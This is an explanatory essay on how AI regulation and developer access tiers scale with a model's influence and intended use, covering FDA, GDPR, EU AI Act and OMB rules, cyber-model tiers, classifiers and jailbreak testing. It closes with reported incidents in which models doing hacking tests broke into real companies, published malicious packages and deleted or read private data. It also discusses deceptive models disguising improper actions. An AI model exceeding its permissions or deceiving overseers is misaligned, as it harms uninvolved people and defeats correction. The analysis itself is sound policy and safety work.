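The FDA's main example is Drug A, a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab values, so that low-risk participants can go home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. The model alone would decide who leaves, and someone who has the reaction at home may not get proper treatment.

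In the FDA's other example, AI checks images of every vial of Drug B for the right fill level. The wrong volume could cause a medication error, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

Suppose the company making Drug A adds a blood test a few hours after the dose, and sends a participant home only if the model and the test both indicate low risk. The consequence of a wrong decision stays high, because the FDA rates it regardless of how the company uses the model. But the model's influence falls, so by the reasoning in the vial example, the model risk would probably fall to medium. To lower the consequence, the company would have to change the question, for instance by keeping everyone in hospital and using the model only to decide whom the nurses check first.

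The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models but gives no figures. As a made-up example, if a reaction at home is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, a participant should stay overnight whenever the chance of a reaction is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

| | Model alone | Model and blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants the model labels low-risk | 1,000 | 1,000 |
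| Kept in hospital because of the blood test | 0 | 99 |
| Sent home | 1,000 | 901 |
| Reactions at home | 5 | 1 |
| Risk for each person sent home | 0.5% | 0.11% |

The model fails the 0.2% limit on its own but passes with the blood test. The test catches four of the five participants who would have had a reaction, but also keeps 95 others in hospital unnecessarily.

With the blood test, the company also needs less evidence about the model. If none of n participants has a reaction, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the model alone meets the 0.2% limit, the company would need at least 1,500 low-risk participants with no reactions. With the blood test, the model's low-risk group could have a reaction rate of up to about 0.9%. About 335 participants with no reactions would be enough to show that, so a company without 1,500 earlier participants has a good reason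 to add the test.

The FDA may ask for very little paperwork for a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask how the company designed and trained the model, where the data came from, how the company kept the test data separate, and how uncertain the results are. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

If the model falls short at the last step, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, train on more data, add safeguards or try a different kind of model. It can also narrow or abandon the use.

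Adding evidence helps only if it can catch the model's mistakes. A doctor who rereads the lab values that the model used may misjudge the same participants, much as a witness may pick out the same lookalike as face recognition software. In the vial example, measuring a sample can also miss the AI's mistakes. If 20 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and staff measure 50, they have only about a 10% chance of measuring any of the underfilled ones. The sample would reveal a badly adjusted filling machine, but the AI is almost the only check for rare faults, so calling its influence low understates it.

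### When a credit score is a decision

A drug company knows how it will use its own model, but a company that makes credit scores sells them to other businesses, which decide how much weight to give them.

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

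Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in effect argued that it supplied a credit score and the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

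The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If the score were only a "preparatory act" and the bank's refusal were the only decision, the borrower couldn't get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one, because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

### What the ruling means for the score's maker

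If clients draw strongly on a score, the GDPR prohibits the agency from producing it automatically unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A law that authorizes scoring must require sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors. The German court doubted that its national law qualified, because that law regulated how businesses used scores but not how agencies produced them.

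Suppose an agency sells two banks credit scores calculated in the same way. The first bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its cut-off. At the second, a loan officer checks the payslips and rent payments of these low-scoring applicants and lends to 40 of every 100. The score counts as a decision at the first bank, but probably not at the second.

The credit agency could treat every score as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which is safe but expensive, or find out how its clients use the scores. A contract telling banks not to rely on the score alone would help little if they still refused almost everyone below the cut-off, since the EU Court of Justice relied on how banks behaved. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. By the same reasoning, Article 22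 could cover a company that scores tenants for landlords.

A landlord might also buy a score that the agency designed for loans. That score may poorly predict whether a tenant will pay the rent, because people often put rent ahead of other debts. A separate GDPR rule forbids companies to process personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. But neither that rule nor the SCHUFA ruling sets a minimum standard for the score. The ruling mainly gives people ways to discover and challenge errors, which help only if they know about the score and have time to pursue a complaint.

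### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the SCHUFA ruling, an agency may not learn that its score was a decision until a bank has used it. The EU's AI Act mostly fixes the legal duties attached to a system before the provider, usually its developer, puts it on the market. Those duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose.

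A system is *high-risk* if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. A separate route covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so a score like SCHUFA's would be high-risk even if every bank treated it as a minor factor.

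Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers can't avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service if their examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, a product is high-risk if its terms forbid using it for hiring decisions but its advertisement shows it ranking job applicants. The Commission also treats a system offered for a broad range of tasks as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses.

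This is a sensible way to handle developers who declare a narrow use to get an easier test. It doesn't help when the provider's materials really do describe a narrow use and customers ignore them. What those customers do counts as misuse, and the product keeps its original classification.

### Preparatory and procedural tasks

Some systems on the list are exempt because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists exemptions for narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for unusual patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. A system that profiles people can't qualify. This rules out a credit score like SCHUFA's, because the EU court counted its scoring as profiling.

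The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly, as its examples show.

| What the system does | Can it be exempt? |
|---|---|
| Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Yes |
| Converts visa documents to text and marks exact duplicates | Yes |
| Labels visa documents "useful" or "less useful" | Unlikely |
| Scores or ranks the material an official will assess | Unlikely |
| Compares finished benefit decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies | Yes, if an official properly reviews what it finds |
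| Recommends how to decide a case | Not as a preparatory task |

Even a ranking that only decides which file an official opens first would therefore probably not count as a narrow procedural task. The rail operator's ranking, which also only set a reading order, still led to rejections.

A provider can't avoid the EU's high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless on their own. If one program extracts facts from an application, another scores them and a third sorts the results, the Commission assesses the three programs together. It treats AI agents that work together on a high-risk task the same way.

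The EU AI Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, but it didn't release a draft until May 19. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a customer changes the purpose

A business that uses someone else's AI system is a *deployer* under the Act. If it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, it can become the legal provider and take on the provider's duties. Suppose a retailer buys an assistant to summarize customer emails, and its personnel department starts using the assistant to score job applications. The retailer now has to show that the software meets the requirements for a high-risk hiring system, even though the software itself hasn't changed.

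The retailer may know very little about how the assistant works. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original maker is no longer the legal provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing where relevant. Refusing can lead to a fine.

The maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Any company can easily add such a restriction to its contracts. The exemption seems fair to a developer that never wanted to sell hiring software, but it could leave the retailer responsible for tests it can't carry out. In that case, the retailer should stop using the assistant to score applicants.

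None of these duties applies yet. The omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. If a private employer buys a ranking tool in November 2027 and its recruiters gradually stop reading low-ranked applications, the tool will have more influence over hiring, but the rules generally still won't apply to it because its design hasn't changed.

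### The "principal basis" test in Washington

US federal agencies follow a rule closer to the FDA's idea of influence. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI and requires agencies to have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly.

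OMB classes AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety (Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*). Agencies must test such systems before deployment. OMB also presumes that some uses are high-impact, including some that set terms of employment.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applies the test to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OPM considers that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Human oversight alone doesn't exempt an output, because the official's own work must justify the decision.

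The EU would treat many of the same systems differently. If software recommends refusing a benefit and an official studies the whole file before agreeing, the recommendation might not be a principal basis for the decision under OPM's reasoning. The system is still high-risk under the Commission's guidelines because it makes a specific recommendation.

The difference makes some sense. An EU provider may sell to hundreds of offices and can't know how carefully each will review the output, whereas a US agency is judging its own use and can check how its officials review it. But the agency also has an interest in believing that they review everything properly, because this saves it work.

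### Who judges the influence

| Rule | What triggers stricter duties | Who judges this first |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | High influence, serious consequences, or both | The company, ideally in discussion with the FDA |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Clients draw strongly on the score | The score's maker, then an authority or court if someone complains |
| EU AI Act | A listed purpose, with no exemption | The provider |
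| M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision | The agency that uses it |

In every row, the organization that makes the first assessment would benefit from a low rating. The FDA reduces this problem by urging companies to discuss the rating before they run their tests. An EU provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The EU reduced the information providers must register but still lets authorities request the full assessment.

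An output's influence is also easy to misjudge, because people might have made the same decisions without it. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, its loan officers might have refused 95% of those applicants without seeing the scores. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decisions matched the risk tool's recommendations only slightly more often when the judge saw them.

That result counts against the Commission's assumption that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role. But the trial covered one county, and a provider can't run a trial in every customer's office before selling its product. A rule based on the type of output is cruder, but the provider can apply it before the sale.

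A regulator could ignore influence and set the standard from the consequences alone. This would protect patients if a hospital later dropped a second check. But the makers of Drug A would need evidence from 1,500 participants whether or not they added the blood test, so they would have less reason to add it. Grading by influence is worthwhile when the other evidence is real and somebody can verify that it continues to be used.

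### Review on paper

Suppose an official has eight hours to decide 120 benefit cases, each with a software recommendation. Four minutes per case might be enough to read and sign the recommendation, but probably not to check the supporting documents. Under OPM's test, the recommendation should count as a principal basis for the decision, whatever the agency's policy says about human review.

A similar problem arises in hiring when an official carefully reviews only the top-ranked applicants. That review may justify the choice among them, but it can't justify rejecting the rest. An agency that applied the test only to the person it hired would miss nearly all the decisions the software made.

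The AI Act is harder to evade this way, because a provider can't make a high-risk system exempt just by requiring a human to approve its output. Among other duties, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But an official with four minutes per case could still oversee the system poorly, so classifying it as high-risk won't by itself protect the applicant.

### Finding out that the use has changed

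Most of these rules work best when somebody reports a change of use. Relying on complaints from the people affected is slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. She also knew that a score existed, which many people affected by an AI output don't know.

The FDA expects companies to keep checking a model's performance and to report changes that affect that performance. These steps might not reveal a change in the model's role. If the makers of Drug B stopped measuring sample vials, the model's influence would rise from low to high, but its accuracy figures would stay the same.

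US agencies report their uses of AI every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), they don't have to list every use of ordinary commercial software, but they must report each high-impact use individually. An office assistant that officials start using to assess benefit claims should therefore appear in the next report, if the agency notices the new use and classifies it correctly. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that the government's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. An official who used a word processor's built-in assistant to compare job applicants might therefore fall outside the rules.

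The EU's register has a similar limit because it relies on what providers declare. A retailer that turns an email assistant into a hiring tool becomes the legal provider, but an authority may not know unless the retailer, an employee or a rejected applicant tells it.

An authority could look for such changes by comparing decisions made with and without the output. Suppose software recommends refusing 2,000 benefit claims, and officials overrule it in only 12, or 0.6%. The low rate could mean that the software is very good or that nobody is checking it. The authority could pick 200 of those claims at random and have other officials decide them without seeing the recommendation. If those officials granted 40 claims, or 20%, the recommendation would clearly be leading officials to refuse claims they would otherwise grant. The comparison wouldn't show whether the software or the second group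 of officials was right, but an agency that had classified the software as a minor aid would have to reclassify it and test it properly.

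## Frontier models released in tiers of use

A benefits agency can test whether a recommendation sways its officials because it knows which decision the software feeds. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know this. One customer may use the model to summarize a lease while another uses it to look for security flaws in a bank's website. The second customer could be the bank's own security team or a thief, and either might send exactly the same request.

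Because these models have no single intended use, developers have started sorting users, requests and settings into *access tiers*, each with its own conditions. They have taken this furthest in cybersecurity, where the same output can protect a company or help someone steal from it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

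Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to secure their own systems and open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

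The case for this first tier depended on who the users were and how they would use the output. If the model reports a flaw in a partner's own browser, the partner can patch it, and a false report wastes a few hours of an engineer's time. Anthropic said a wider release of such models would require safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable model.

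### How far ahead the model was

Restricting a model helps only if outsiders can't get the same ability elsewhere. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a model on trend would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits by about November 2026, so the restriction gave defenders a head start of months.

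The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the partners may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

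Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. That could make triage much faster. If 20 of 100 reported flaws are real and each report takes an hour to check, an engineer spends five hours per real flaw. If 80 are real, the engineer spends an hour and a quarter. The model raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, an ability attackers also want. Anthropic therefore couldn't remove that ability without making the model less useful to defenders.

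### One model released twice

On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with separate AI systems called *classifiers* that screen for misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

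For Fable 5, Anthropic had to show that strangers couldn't easily get around the classifiers. When testers didn't try to evade them, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, and found none, though the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test. These results are good evidence that Fable 5 would resist misuse by an amateur, but weaker evidence that it would resist a well-funded gang with months to try.

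The classifiers block many harmless requests on purpose, which can be sensible when a missed attack would do much more harm. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, and the classifiers divert 4,000 sessions to Opus 4.8, including 9 of the attacks. Only one diversion in 444 stops an attack. The diversions are still worthwhile if letting an attack through is more than about 443 times as bad as giving an honest user a weaker answer, which seems likely if the attack could shut down a hospital. Sending a request to Opus 4.8 also does less harm than refusing it, so Anthropic can justify a lower threshold for blocking.

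The same classifiers would badly disrupt a security team's work. If 9,000 of the team's 10,000 sessions concern cybersecurity and one of those is an attack by a rogue employee, the classifiers would divert all 9,000 to stop one attack. Vetting the team makes attacks rarer, and its work makes each false alarm more harmful. Both are reasons to lift the safeguards for that team and keep them for the public.

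### The June shutdown

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

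Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Stanford security expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). The government lifted the controls on June 30.

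Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposes scoring each one by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. This amounts to judging a jailbreak by what an attacker could do with it, which is a better test than whether the safeguards ever fail. But a developer has an interest in a low score, so somebody else should do the scoring.

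Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so it now interrupts programmers more often to prevent something that weaker models would do anyway.

### What each tier has to prove

Anthropic kept the split in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced the company's simpler vetting scheme in October.

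| Tier | Permitted work | Main proof, besides identity | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking vulnerabilities | A description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | A record in this kind of work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | The same work on critical systems, such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and an account of what the Red Team tier doesn't allow | Up to 25 |

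Applicants must provide stronger proof as the possible harm grows, much as in the FDA's guidance on drug models. But the FDA asks for evidence of the model's accuracy in a particular use, while most of the evidence here is about the applicant. An in-house red team, whose job is to attack its employer's systems, must also confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. This confirmation is closer to evidence about purpose, though Anthropic still has to rely on the team's word.

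Anthropic also restricts what happens to the output. Approval covers only work on an organization's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. Under the managed-service option, the client receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

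### OpenAI's version

In June, OpenAI also started with a small group, limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the Trump administration. It said it didn't want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. In August it set up two tiers for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, and Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work.

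OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests in a test, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%.

The right pass mark for this test depends on who will use the model. A 95% completion rate would be alarming in a model open to the public, while a 1.5% rate would make a model useless to a team hired to break into its client's network. The figures also measure willingness more than skill. On another test, which scored both the vulnerabilities a model found and its written reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

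Blue changed so little on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses such requests even without a filter. OpenAI had to train a different model for Red, whereas Anthropic removed the safeguards from the model it already had. This affects what each company has to test. Anthropic checked Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. OpenAI can't assume that the extra training didn't change its model's behavior and abilities, so it measured GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking ability separately. It rated the model's risk "High", the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's and below "Critical".

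OpenAI first released the next version, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers because of worries about misuse, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Even organizations already in Red need separate approval to use the model, and OpenAI bars all Daybreak users from giving their own customers access.

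Vetting gives developers a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A large bank can easily produce certificates and test reports, but a two-person firm that protects small clinics may struggle to. Anthropic does let individuals apply for its Defense tier and aims to answer within two days. This option helps with everyday defensive work but not with break-in tests.

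### Human review in usage policies

Most people affected by a model's output have nothing to do with cybersecurity. When a company uses a chatbot to screen job applicants or advise patients, the developer controls that use mainly through its usage policy. OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as medicine, law, credit and employment. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in similar areas before they took effect, and required businesses to disclose that they were using AI.

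These clauses set conditions based on the decision an output feeds, but a developer can't easily enforce them. Review happens on the customer's side, so a developer can see that a customer has submitted 5,000 job applications but not whether a recruiter then read each file for ten minutes or approved the model's ranking with one click.

The cybersecurity programs suggest a stricter approach. Before a security firm can serve clients, Anthropic asks who operates the model, what the clients receive and which company officer signs off. A developer could ask a company that sells hiring software the same questions, and also request a sample of cases in which reviewers overruled the model. Checking every small employer this way would be far too expensive, but a few vendors of hiring or medical software may each serve thousands of customers, so checking those vendors would cover many decisions.

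### Internal use as a tier

A developer can also keep a model to itself. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. By late November OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra among the models that customers could use with standard safeguards.

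That month Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Anthropic is right about this, because internal use removes only some of the risks. Outside criminals can't send requests to an internal model unless they break in. But the model has the same dispositions as it would after release, and staff may give it access to source code, computing power and the training of its successors, which no customer could offer. Models have also broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, so a model can harm outsiders before it is released.

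A developer should therefore set a pass mark for internal use too, based on what the model can access. For example, a model might overstep its permissions in one task in 10,000. In a customer's sealed test environment, an overstep may waste an afternoon's work. If the developer's staff give the model 50,000 tasks a week with access to the company's systems, it will overstep about five times a week, and one bad case could affect every later model.

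The best argument for holding a model back is that the developer gains time to fix it, but defenders then have to wait for it too. OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI at scale. A long internal phase could therefore leave hospitals and banks worse protected, particularly if a less careful developer releases a similar model in the meantime.

### Writing the use into the evaluation

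*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a questionnaire in which evaluators would record, among other things, an evaluation's purpose along with its result. The purpose might be to guide a model's development, help a buyer choose between models, show whether a system is ready for release, or advance research. These purposes require different information. A developer wants quick results with detailed errors, while a regulator deciding on release cares more about rare failures with serious consequences.

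*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about a benchmark, the model and the test run in one record. The framework covers an evaluation's goals and context, where an evaluator could name the decision that a result informs. The researchers applied the cards to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For the median benchmark, public information filled in only 10.7% of the documentation fields, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a model setting. A reader who can't tell how a tester got a score has little chance of working out which decisions it supports.

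Holmes and colleagues want context specification to start with the organization that will use the system, which would write a "Context Brief" before anyone chooses a test. The brief records intended and likely uses, the decisions ahead (such as whether to continue with a pilot), what remains uncertain, and which questions testers can answer from the model's outputs alone. For the rail operator, a test of outputs could show whether the software ranks similar applicants consistently, but testers would have to watch the recruiters to learn whether they stop reading after the first 30 names.

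The method belongs to a wider project called FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the project's plan to have large panels of people try commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and report how they used, repurposed or abandoned them. FRAME is meant to measure differences between users, which most benchmarks treat as noise. That could reveal drift of use before it does damage. But the panels will use harmless stand-ins for high-stakes tasks, so the results may share the weakness of the UK chatbot experiment, whose participants only imagined their symptoms.

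No developer could write a brief for every use of a general-purpose model, but it could write one for each access tier, since it has already decided who belongs there and what they may do. For Daybreak Red, the decision in the brief might be whether to let a vetted team run the model against a system the team has permission to test. OpenAI would then need to know how often the model strays onto systems outside the agreed scope, as well as how often it completes the task.

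### When the output leaves the tier

Every tier depends on the developer knowing who is asking and why, and identity is easier to check than intent. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, and OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September. These checks make it harder to steal or fake an account, but they don't show whether a real security researcher plans to sell what the model finds.

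Developers can watch for a change of purpose after approval. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that might each look innocent alone. It makes exceptions for some organizations. Anthropic also can't learn much from monitoring about what users do after they copy an answer elsewhere.

Vetting a user does not stop someone else from misusing an output, even if the output is fit for its intended use. A tester might write an exploit to prove to a bank that a flaw is urgent, and a thief who steals the tester's report could use the exploit right away. People can also use outputs in bulk to train a competing model that has none of the original's safeguards, which is why Fable 5's classifiers screen for such attempts.

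Developers can at least control when they disclose vulnerabilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published technical details only for flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw now. Once most users have installed the patch, a leaked exploit does much less harm. Until then, a restricted model's output can be as dangerous as the model itself, so a tier that allows exploit writing needs rules for storing and sharing the results as well as for choosing the users.

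## Alignment tests and the intended use of a model

Alignment tests try to measure a model's *dispositions*, such as a tendency to deceive people or exceed its permissions. These tendencies may appear in many uses. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have different safeguards, but they share the dispositions of their underlying model. If developers set a different pass mark for each use, the same model could pass an alignment test for approving refunds and fail it for managing hospital records.

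### Errors that can be corrected in time

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates low-stakes settings from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, no single action does much harm, so the developer has time to notice bad behavior and retrain the model before the damage adds up. In a high-stakes setting, one action may do irreversible harm.

Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in one of every 1,000 decisions. An online shop uses it to approve 2,000 refunds a day, and each improper refund costs $20. If the shop takes 30 days to notice and fix the problem, it makes 60 improper refunds and loses $1,200.

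A hospital group uses the same model to manage its patient records. Ten times a month, the model makes a decision that could permanently destroy the records, which would cost the group $50 million. The expected loss over the same 30 days is $500,000. Retraining the model afterwards wouldn't restore the records. To reduce the expected loss to the shop's $1,200, the model would have to overstep in no more than about one decision in 417,000.

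The hospital group also needs far more evidence than the shop. By the 3/n rule from the Drug A example, 3,000 clean trials would show that the model is good enough for the shop. The hospital group would need 1.25 million, each giving the model a realistic chance to destroy something valuable, and nobody can stage that many.

Testers can't use real high-stakes situations to test a model's alignment. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a model could actually succeed in going rogue. A failure on a real dangerous input might be the disaster the test was meant to prevent, so testers have to build imitations, which a model may recognize.

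Christiano accepts that things could still go badly wrong through thousands of small steps if people can't understand what an AI system is doing. The shop's loss, for example, is limited to $1,200 only if somebody can recognize an improper refund.

### Why a tendency is harder to confine than an output

A hospital can try to confine a scan flag to the reading queue, but it can't confine a model's tendency to overreach in the same way, because the model keeps that tendency when somebody connects it to something new. If a shop later lets its refund assistant pay suppliers, an improper payment might cost $200,000 instead of $20. The staff may not think to retest the model, since it hasn't changed.

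This objection is strongest for deception. An easier pass mark makes sense in low-stakes settings because people can find errors and correct them. An auditor can see a careless model's improper refunds in the accounts, but a deceptive model might disguise them as proper ones, and after three years the shop would have lost about $44,000 without knowing it. A tendency to deceive therefore undermines the reason for the easier pass mark. This is a good argument for holding every model to one strict standard on deception, even if the standard for carelessness varies with the use.

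A model may show a tendency in some settings but not in others, in which case a tester has to know which settings matter. Anthropic learned this in 2026 from tests that went wrong.

### Hacking exercises that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration in exercises built by an outside partner connected them to the internet.

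Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As part of a simulation | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
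| Internal research model | Broke into an outside party's system | As part of a replica of the internet | It stopped after realizing that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and deleted user data at a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | As a real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's private information | As part of the exercise | It used up its token budget, after several attempts to give up |

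In the setting Anthropic had described, the task was to break in, and nobody's data was at risk. On the real internet, the same actions harmed people who had not agreed to take part. Because a mistake there would do much more harm, the models should have needed far more certainty before acting.

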